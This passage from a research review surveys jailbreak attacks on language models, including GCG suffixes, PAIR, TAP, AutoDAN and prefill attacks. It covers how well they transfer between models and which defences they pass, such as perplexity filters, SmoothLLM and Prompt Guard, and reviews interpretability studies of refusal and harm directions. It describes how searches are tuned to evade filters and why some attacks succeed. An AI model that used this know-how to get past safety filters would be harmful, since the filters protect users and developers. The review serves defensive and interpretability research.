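Transfer rates in this study were low partly because some suffixes worked only on their source model, and partly because others hardly worked even there. The judge, Llama Guard, may also have missed some successes, and answers were limited to 64 tokens.

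Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They dispute that GCG reliably finds suffixes that transfer to well-protected models, though they do not rule out that such suffixes exist. In the 2025 journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, they describe transfer as "poor and inconsistent". Suffixes that worked on the more vulnerable models usually also worked on new kinds of requests to the same model, so many were universal in the usual sense without transferring to other models.

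In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied what distinguishes the suffixes that transfer. For each of two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, they made 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 requests. For Vicuna and Llama 2, they used one published suffix per request. They then tried suffixes on requests other than those the suffixes were made for.

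Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix that worked on one would work on the other.

The best predictor of success was how far a suffix moved the model's activations away from its refusal direction, the activation pattern associated with refusing. In a statistical model that combined three such measurements, an increase of one standard deviation in this movement multiplied the odds of success by about 2.4 on Llama 3.2 and 12 on Qwen, with the other measurements at their averages. The predictions were still rough, with a pseudo R², a measure of fit, that ranged from 0.07 on Vicuna to 0.28 on Qwen.

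Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward a larger push. On 20 requests to Llama 3.2, the share of successful request-suffix pairs rose from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent with the best of six settings. This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but the gain was small.

Most of the analysis concerned transfer between requests on one model. Between models, suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Similarly, PAIR's GPT-4 prompts worked better on GPT-3.5 and Gemini than its Vicuna prompts did. Attacks that work on a well-protected model may be stronger in general, but in PAIR's case a simpler possibility is that the requests it succeeded on with GPT-4 were the easier ones.

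### Transfer to models of 2025 and 2026

Evidence on recent models suggests that old-style suffixes transfer poorly, while some readable attacks still transfer. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the newest target in the tests by Chu and colleagues. Against it, GCG suffixes from Vicuna succeeded on 45 per cent of questions, compared with 49 per cent for plain questions. TAP's prompts succeeded on 66 per cent, and the template with random search on 85 per cent.

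In Luo and Han's 2026 tests, transferred suffixes did no better than repeated plain requests on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. None of these figures comes from a leading model of late 2026, so they are only an indirect guide to current systems. The failure of suffixes found with the 2023 algorithm is also weak evidence about newer search methods, or about searches on source models more similar to the target.

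### Perplexity filters

A suffix that transfers is of little use if a filter stops it first. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary sentences have fairly low perplexity because each word limits what is likely to come next. GCG's loss has no term for how natural the suffix looks, so the search can choose tokens that almost never appear together.

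Suppose a 15-token request has an average negative log probability of 3 per token, and a 20-token suffix has an average of 10. The request alone has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. With the suffix, the average over all 35 tokens is 7 and the perplexity is about 1,100, which a filter can easily detect.

Soon after GCG appeared, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter against its suffixes on five open models, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The filter blocked any prompt with a higher perplexity than every plain AdvBench request. Without the filter, the suffixes succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to Vicuna and 96 per cent to Guanaco. At most 1 per cent of prompts with a suffix got past the filter on any model.

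The filter also wrongly stopped an average of 6 per cent of ordinary instructions, and a stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time stopped 9 per cent. If one prompt in 10,000 contained an attack suffix, the stricter filter would block about 890 harmless prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues consider this too many false alarms to refuse flagged prompts outright, and suggest sending them to further checks.

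Chao and colleagues compared a perplexity filter with SmoothLLM, a defence that four of PAIR's six authors developed in 2023. For GPT-3.5, they used GCG suffixes transferred from Vicuna.

| Attack and target | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| GCG on GPT-3.5 | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 51% | 17% | 10% |
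| PAIR on GPT-4 | 48% | 40% | 25% |

The filter stopped nearly every suffix on Vicuna but few of PAIR's prompts, as the definition of perplexity would suggest. The large drop for PAIR on GPT-3.5 is odd, since its prompts should be no more unusual there. Some of those jailbreaks may have worked only some of the time and failed when the team sent them again.

### Garbling and paraphrasing the prompt

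SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's answers. Chao and colleagues used ten copies with 10 per cent of the characters changed. This breaks up a GCG suffix, whose effect depends on exact tokens. If each character of a 100-character suffix had an independent 10 per cent chance of changing, the whole suffix would survive about 3 times in 100,000. PAIR lost less of its effectiveness because a readable story stays readable with typing errors.

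Best-of-N jailbreaking uses similar garbling to cause jailbreaks, but it needs only one garbled copy to succeed, whereas getting past the defence takes a majority. If each copy has a 5 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 40 per cent, and the chance that at least six succeed is about 3 in a million. The defence requires the model to generate ten answers to every prompt instead of one.

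Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 79 to 5 per cent, the same as without an attack. On Guanaco it fell from 96 to 33 per cent, against 31 per cent without an attack. But paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10 to 15 per cent.

Splitting words into unusual tokens, a gentler defence, only reduced GCG's success on Vicuna to 52 per cent. It also made plain harmful requests somewhat more successful, perhaps because safety training had rarely covered text split this way. Further training on hand-written harmful prompts barely changed how well the suffixes worked. Training on GCG suffixes would have been too slow for the team because finding one could take hours.

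### Searches that avoid the filters

These results mostly describe attackers who ignore the defence. Jain and colleagues also tried adding a perplexity term to GCG's loss:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss for the agreeable opening + α × loss for perplexity

With 20-token suffixes and α = 0.1, the prompts nearly always passed the simple filter but rarely passed the stricter 10-token version, and they became much less effective. Suffixes of 10 tokens did better, succeeding 52 per cent of the time and passing the stricter filter 32 per cent of the time. If those outcomes were independent, about 17 per cent of the suffixes would do both. The filter made the attack considerably harder but did not prevent it entirely.

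Paraphrasing had a different weakness, because the paraphraser itself could be attacked. When the researchers used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and gave the attacker its weights, GCG found a prompt that made the model reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly. An attacker without those weights would find this much harder.

Jain and colleagues left open whether better searches would appear. AutoDAN, which came out about a month later, and COLD both searched for readable text. Chu and colleagues tested such methods against eight defences, including a perplexity filter and Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreak prompts. The table gives each method's average success rates over the models it could attack.

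| Method | No filter | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, a popular user template | 62% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| COLD | 45% | 45% | 39% | 17% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack, which uses harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |

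AutoDAN and COLD show that search can produce prompts that pass a perplexity filter. However, AutoDAN starts from a familiar DAN prompt, and Prompt Guard caught every prompt it produced. COLD's prompts are more varied, but their 45 per cent success rate is only about 5 points above the rate for plain questions on the same models.

The template with random search passed the perplexity filter despite its unreadable suffix, probably because the long, readable template lowered the average perplexity. If 300 readable tokens preceded the 20-token suffix from the earlier example, the perplexity of the whole prompt would be only about 31. A filter that checked short stretches of text would be more likely to detect the suffix.

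Perplexity filters can also block text in unfamiliar languages. In Chu's tests, translating requests into Zulu succeeded 30 per cent of the time without a filter and 4 per cent with one. A filter that blocks harmful Zulu requests because the language is unfamiliar would probably block many harmless ones too.

PAIR, TAP and DrAttack were harder to stop because they write a new, natural-looking prompt for each request. All eight defences together still let 16 to 36 per cent of their attacks through. PAIR and TAP can also run against a filtered model and revise whatever it blocks, so a determined attacker might get more through.

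## What jailbreaks do inside a model

Success rates measure how often an attack works, not why it works. Even with access to the model's weights, GCG can find a working suffix without providing an explanation for its success. Wei and colleagues hypothesized that jailbreaks succeed through competing objectives and mismatched generalization. They were studying closed models, so they could test these hypotheses only by changing parts of a prompt and counting refusals.

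The attacks gave few clues about how jailbreaks worked inside a model, since a DAN prompt and a GCG suffix have no obvious feature in common. Researchers knew how developers train models to refuse, but not which internal computations produce a refusal, so they could not check what an attack had disrupted.

Two explanations for why jailbreaks work seemed possible. A jailbreak might disguise a request so well that the model processes it as harmless. Or the model's activations might still differ reliably between harmful and harmless requests, but the jailbreak stops that difference from leading to a refusal. In the second case, a developer could monitor the difference and block the request, but in the first, such a monitor would fail along with the model's safety training.

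### Finding directions in activations

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers updates the list. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers treat each of these lists as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

The usual method is to subtract one average from another. Researchers run the model on many harmful requests, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and average them. They do the same for harmless requests, and the difference between the two averages is a direction that points from harmless to harmful. To measure how closely the activations a on a new prompt line up with a direction v, they often use cosine similarity:

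cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (|a| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model stored just two numbers per token, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the first number carries the harm signal. A typical harmful request has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with this direction, and a typical harmless one has 0.45. One jailbreak might lower the first number, giving (1, 2), while another might add unrelated content, giving (5, 10). Both reduce the cosine similarity to 0.45, although the second leaves the harm signal unchanged. A fall in cosine similarity can therefore mean either that the signal has weakened or that unrelated content has increased.

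### Early experiments on Vicuna and Llama 2

In October 2023, a team led by Andy Zou published *Representation Engineering*, which included a search for an internal signal of harmfulness in Vicuna 13B. The team compared the model's activations on 64 harmful requests from AdvBench with its activations on 64 harmless requests from ordinary chats. The resulting direction in activation space separated new harmful and harmless requests with over 90 per cent accuracy.

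The researchers then tried two jailbreaks, a plain instruction to begin the answer by agreeing and a GCG suffix. Vicuna refused 99 per cent of harmful requests without an attack, 65 per cent with the instruction and 16 per cent with the suffix. Yet the direction still separated harmful from harmless requests with over 90 per cent accuracy under both attacks, so the model apparently represented requests as harmful even when it answered them.

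A second experiment supports this. When the team amplified the harm signal wherever it was already present, refusals under the suffix rose from 16 to 83 per cent. Vicuna still followed 92 per cent of harmless instructions in that test, down from 98 per cent.

The evidence covers only two attacks on one model. AdvBench requests also differ from ordinary chats in topic and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences. Accuracy depends only on whether harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, so a jailbreak could weaken the signal a good deal without lowering accuracy.

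*Representation Engineering* also found that internal signals other than harm affect refusal. Pushing the activations of Llama 2 13B in a direction associated with happiness raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 100 per cent, while pushing them towards sadness had no effect.

In December 2023, researchers searched Llama 2 7B for the components that produce refusals, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used 32 requests for instructions on making something, half for harmful objects and half for harmless ones such as pies and teddy bears. They copied activations from a harmful request into the model while it processed a harmless one.

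Copying the outputs of six attention heads at a single token was enough to make the model start refusing, and doubling their strength made it explicitly refuse to explain how to make a pie. But weakening the same six heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so it must have had other ways to produce refusals. A successful jailbreak would have to deal with those as well.

### Jailbreak vectors

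Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested many more kinds of attack, using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Their study was first published in June 2024 and presented at a computational linguistics conference in 2026. They took most of the jailbreaks from Wei and colleagues' collection, leaving out Base64 and another letter-based encoding, and added others, including Italian translations, requests split into pieces and GCG suffixes.

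For each type of jailbreak j, they calculated a jailbreak vector, which is the average change in activations when the jailbreak is added to a request:

vⱼ = (1/|D|) × Σ (a_jail − a_base)

Here a_jail is the activation with the jailbreak, a_base is the activation for the same request without it, and D is the set of requests. Both activations come from the last token of the instruction, at a middle layer. Because each request appears in both versions, its subject largely cancels out. The team kept the 12 to 14 jailbreak types that worked best on each model, since a vector from a failed jailbreak would provide little information about successful ones.

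The changes in activations clustered by jailbreak type. Even the GCG examples clustered together, although each request had a different, unreadable suffix. On the Vicuna models, similar kinds of prompt, such as those that used an evil persona, also lay close together.

The vectors for different types were still similar, with every pair having a positive cosine similarity, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions would almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. If each vector were the sum of a shared part and a part unique to its type, all at right angles to one another, a similarity of 0.5 would mean that the shared part made up half of each vector's squared length. This is consistent with both a common mechanism and differences between attacks.

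The team next tested whether the shared part affected the model's behaviour. They took 20 successful examples of each jailbreak type and subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model answered. The table shows how many jailbreaks still worked, averaged across all types.

| Model | After subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting the GCG vector | After subtracting a random vector |
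|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 0% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 0% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 0% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | not tested | 71% |

A vector from one type of attack stopped nearly all the others. Even the GCG vector stopped every role-play and style-based jailbreak in the test. A random vector of the same length stopped only 29 to 43 per cent of attacks, sometimes by making the answer incoherent, whereas the jailbreak vectors usually produced a clear refusal.

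Conversely, adding jailbreak vectors to Vicuna 13B's activations on plain harmful requests led it to answer between 34 and 83 per cent of them, depending on the vector, compared with 3 per cent for a random vector.

### Weaker harm signals do not predict success

Ball and colleagues then measured whether jailbreaks weakened the harm signal. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one while keeping most of its words. The two versions differ less in style than AdvBench and ordinary chats do, so they make a better comparison.

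Adding a successful jailbreak usually lowered the cosine similarity with the harm direction, measured at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT 7B. This can be consistent with the earlier result from Vicuna because the two studies measured different things. Harmful requests can lose much of their harm signal and still score higher than harmless ones.

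How much a jailbreak lowered the harm signal did not predict how often it worked. Placing the request among several creative writing tasks, including poems, was one of the two jailbreaks that lowered the signal most, but it succeeded on only 33 per cent of requests to Vicuna 13B. On Qwen, a persona prompt lowered the signal less but succeeded on 97 per cent of requests. This suggests that jailbreaks do not work only by hiding harm.

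The researchers suggest that a model may sometimes detect harm without refusing, or that the pressure to follow instructions may outweigh even a fairly strong harm signal. They tested the second idea on Vicuna 13B by looking for a helpfulness direction. The helpfulness signal rose as the harm signal fell, but the results were too preliminary to establish which change mattered. They also stress that their evidence on harm is correlational, so a jailbreak might lower the harm signal only as a side effect.

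### The refusal direction

Also in June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at the tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

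Without this direction, the models answered most of 100 harmful requests that they would normally have refused. With extra activation along it, they refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models otherwise kept nearly all their abilities, so the direction was fairly specific to refusal.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the direction and observed the effect on the answers. They call it the refusal direction because of what it does, but caution that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple description.

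The researchers then used the refusal direction to study an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the 13 models. They ran 128 harmful requests unaltered, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction for the unaltered requests and those with random strings. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests. The random strings did not cause this drop, so extra gibberish alone is not enough to produce it.

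The team also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the tokens of the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix, they drew mainly on the suffix, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. This rules out that the refusal signal only seemed weaker because other content had increased. It also plausibly explains how gibberish can work. The request is still in the prompt, but the heads that would trigger a refusal take less information from it.

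This part of the study covers one suffix on one small model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found that jailbreak prompts reduced activation along the refusal direction. Suffixes that pushed activations further from that direction were more likely to work on other requests too, as the previous section described.

### A shared mechanism or a shared result

The refusal direction may explain why jailbreak vectors resemble one another. Each vector represents the difference between a prompt that the model mostly answers and one that it mostly refuses, so it should include a loss of refusal whatever else the jailbreak does. Subtracting the vector would then restore some of that refusal, whichever jailbreak is in the prompt.

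In that case, the similarity shows only that successful jailbreaks lead to a similar internal state. A story and a string of gibberish might still weaken refusal through different computations. Ball and colleagues are suitably cautious in their conference abstract, writing that different jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

All jailbreaks make a request longer or more complicated, which could account for some of the similarity between their vectors. Comparing jailbreaks with harmless additions to a prompt would help test this. A random vector controls for the size of a change to the activations, but not for the added length or complexity of the prompt.

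In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence against a single mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report 10,800 attempts rather than the expected 10,500, possibly because they also counted the 300 unaltered requests.

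The team then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On attack types included in their training data, their accuracy was more than 80 per cent for three models and at least 70 per cent for the other two, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

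In the harder test, the researchers left one of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data each time, then tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the missing attack was typically below 70 per cent, and probes often did worse than guessing. They did better on Ministral 8B, a model without explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt.

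Some of these tests must have had few successful jailbreaks to learn from, since the best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked on only 14 per cent of requests, or about 42 of 300. The team also notes that a universal feature might exist in a form its probes could not detect.

The two studies' findings can be reconciled because they rest on different comparisons. Ball's team compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, whereas Kirch's compared jailbreaks that succeeded with jailbreaks that failed. Suppose every jailbreak lowers the same refusal signal, but attack A succeeds when the signal falls below 5 and attack B only when it falls below 1. A probe trained on A would learn a threshold of 5. If all the prompts for B score below 5, the probe will predict that every one of them succeeds. On a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, it would be right only half the time, even though both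 attacks lower the same signal.

Kirch's other experiments suggest that different thresholds are only part of the explanation. When the team used the probes to steer the models' activations, non-linear probes changed compliance more than linear ones, which can use only a single direction. A single direction therefore seems to capture only part of what determines whether a jailbreak works.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

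Much of the confusion about whether jailbreaks hide harm comes from treating harm and refusal as one signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, July 2025) found that models represent the two at different tokens. The paper compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds markers after the request to show where the user's message ends.

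The informative cases were requests that the model wrongly answered or wrongly refused. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the prompt resembled those for requests it accepts. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the end of the request therefore mainly reflected harm, while those at the end of the prompt mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

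To check that the harm and refusal directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests. It asked whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing activations along the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

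A commenter on the summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction might mainly encourage the words models use in refusals, rather than represent a broader decision to decline. The experiment still shows that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things.

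When Zhao's team tested jailbreaks, the refusal signal generally fell, but the harm signal stayed strong for some of them. Ball's team measured harm mainly at the end-of-instruction marker, where Zhao's team found the refusal signal, so some of the apparent drop in the harm signal may have been a drop in the refusal signal. When Ball's team averaged over all the tokens of the request instead, the drop was smaller on three of the four models, which is consistent with this explanation.

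In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both directions to compare three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, CodeAttack, disguises a request as computer code. The table describes the signals for successful jailbreaks at a late layer, just before the model began to answer.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong |
| DAN | Strong | Weak |
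| PAIR | Weak | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Weak | Weak |

Each of the original explanations is therefore right for some attacks. DAN leaves the request unchanged and surrounds it with instructions, so it makes sense that the harm signal survives. PAIR rewrites the request to sound reasonable and CodeAttack hides it inside another format, so in both cases the text itself looks less harmful.

The PAIR result is odd because the model answered despite a strong refusal signal. Chua and colleagues argue that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing either the harm signal or the refusal signal, but they do not explain why the model did not refuse here. The harm and refusal directions nearly coincide around the middle of the model and separate only in later layers, so a study of middle layers might miss the difference between DAN and PAIR.

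The harm signal was weak at first but grew stronger as the model wrote its answer. Activations on the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks came to resemble those on openly harmful text, and the signal partly recovered for CodeAttack. A model may detect harm in its own answer after failing to detect it in a disguised request, but by then it has already begun to comply.

Chua's team turned this into a defence by training models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both in the prompt and during the answer. The training cut average attack success on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by more than three quarters.

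### What happens in individual attention heads

Two further studies looked at the components that produce these signals. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, tested seven jailbreak methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. It appeared at USENIX Security in 2026, and an earlier version circulated in 2024 as *JailbreakLens*.

The researchers first trained probes to tell plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to jailbreak prompts. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last layers of Llama 2 7B, they still classified prompts that wrap a request in another task or story as safe, but they classified many AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful. The early-layer result is weaker because the probes only became highly accurate from about the tenth layer, even on plain requests.

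The PAIR result from He's team appears to contradict Chua's finding that PAIR weakens the harm signal, but the team's probes may have measured refusal instead of harm. The team placed them at the last token of the prompt, where activations mainly reflect refusal. Two of the three kinds of probe also gave directions that translated into words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. If the probes did measure refusal, both studies found that the refusal signal stays strong under PAIR.

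He and colleagues then identified one head in each model that promotes refusals and another that promotes agreeable answers. In the table, a value of 1 equals the average activity on plain harmful requests for the refusal head, and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: agreement | Llama 2 7B: refusal | Vicuna 7B: agreement | Vicuna 7B: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
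| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| DeepInception, a nested story | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The paper concludes that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement to differing degrees, but its figures contain exceptions. Even on a single model, Llama 2 7B, the attacks worked in different ways. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head almost exactly as active as before and acted entirely on the agreement head. AutoDAN somewhat weakened the refusal head and hardly affected the agreement head. DeepInception strongly affected both.

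The GCG result also differs from the one on Qwen 1.8B, where a suffix sharply reduced the output of the main refusal heads. The two studies used different models, suffixes and ways of choosing heads, so the difference could have several causes. A finding about one suffix on one model may therefore not hold for GCG in general.

Across the five models, the prompts that shifted these heads most were also the ones the probes most often classified as safe, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The team chose the heads using directions taken from its probes, so some correlation was to be expected. The models are also less varied than five separately developed models would be, because Vicuna is a further-trained version of Llama, and the important heads were in the same places in both.

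He and colleagues also tracked the signals through whole answers. Some jailbroken answers begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active while the model wrote its opening apology, then faded, and the model went on to answer. This may help explain how attacks such as PAIR can succeed despite a strong refusal signal at the start.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, also found that jailbreaks disrupted some components and left others intact, in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used several attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. Some attention heads in early layers responded strongly to plain harmful requests but much more weakly when an attack succeeded. Others, mostly in middle layers, stayed active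 or became more active.

The text of the attack, not the request, weakened the early heads. The heads that stayed active still carried enough information to identify harmful prompts, even though the jailbreaks had got past the model's refusal. Yin and colleagues used such persistent signals as a detector, without further training, and the detector performed about as well as existing methods.

### When the answer has already begun

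The clearest example of a model registering harm and answering anyway comes from attacks in which the user writes the start of the model's reply. Some services allow this, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used it in their attacks on Claude. The model processes the request before it reaches the user's opening words, so those words cannot change how it registered the request.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested four small open models. One of them, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, normally refused all 100 harmful requests, but refused only 3 when its answer began with an agreeable phrase. The requests it answered scored as high on a harm probe as the ones it normally refused. Kwon points out that most of this is true by construction, but the experiment adds evidence that the harm signal was strong to begin with, so a weak signal cannot explain the answers.

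Kwon then strengthened the harm signal while the model was writing. Doing this during the first half of a short answer restored refusals in 42 per cent of cases, about the same as doing it throughout. Doing it only in the second half restored them in 6 per cent, even at double strength. The start of the answer evidently determined whether the model refused or complied.

Blocking attention to the supplied opening also reduced harmful continuations in a base model, which has no safety training. They fell from 64 to 25 per cent, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64 per cent. This suggests that the attack works mostly through a model's ordinary tendency to continue text as it began, rather than by switching off a safety mechanism. The result fits the hypothesis of competing objectives well, at least for this attack.

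Kwon is an independent researcher. Most of the experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, though the basic effect also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model. The result does not apply to jailbreaks that change the request itself, because those can alter the harm signal before the answer starts.

### From small open models to frontier models

Measuring a model's internals requires access to its activations, so outside researchers have mostly studied open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These models are good enough to test general claims. For example, one clear case where a model's activations represent a request as harmful and the model still answers disproves the claim that every jailbreak must hide the harm. Researchers can also change an open model's activations and observe the effect, which they cannot do through a chat service.

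It is harder to know how common each mechanism is in larger models. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters but warn that their results may not hold for leading closed models or later models. Chua and colleagues extended their analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), a study of two models with about 7 billion parameters, leaves larger models and other types of attack to future work.

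Better-defended models also yield fewer successful jailbreaks to study. From about 10,000 attack attempts, Yin and colleagues obtained only 378 usable successes on Llama 2 7B and 176 on Llama 3 8B. They had so few on Llama 3 70B that they treated its results as preliminary. These successes may be unusual, because they come from the requests and attacks that the model handles worst.

The attacks also differ. Most internal studies use published methods such as GCG, PAIR and DAN, but most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used on frontier models came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed systems, including staff of the British and American government AI institutes. Many of these jailbreaks relied on ciphers. Ball's team left out Base64 and a simple letter cipher, and small models often cannot read encoded text, so the internal studies provide little evidence about what happens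 when a model decodes a harmful request and answers it in code.

Measurements at the last token of a prompt also miss separate classifiers and written reasoning before the answer, two other safeguards that frontier models often have. Developers have enough access to their own models to repeat the measurements with the attacks that get through.
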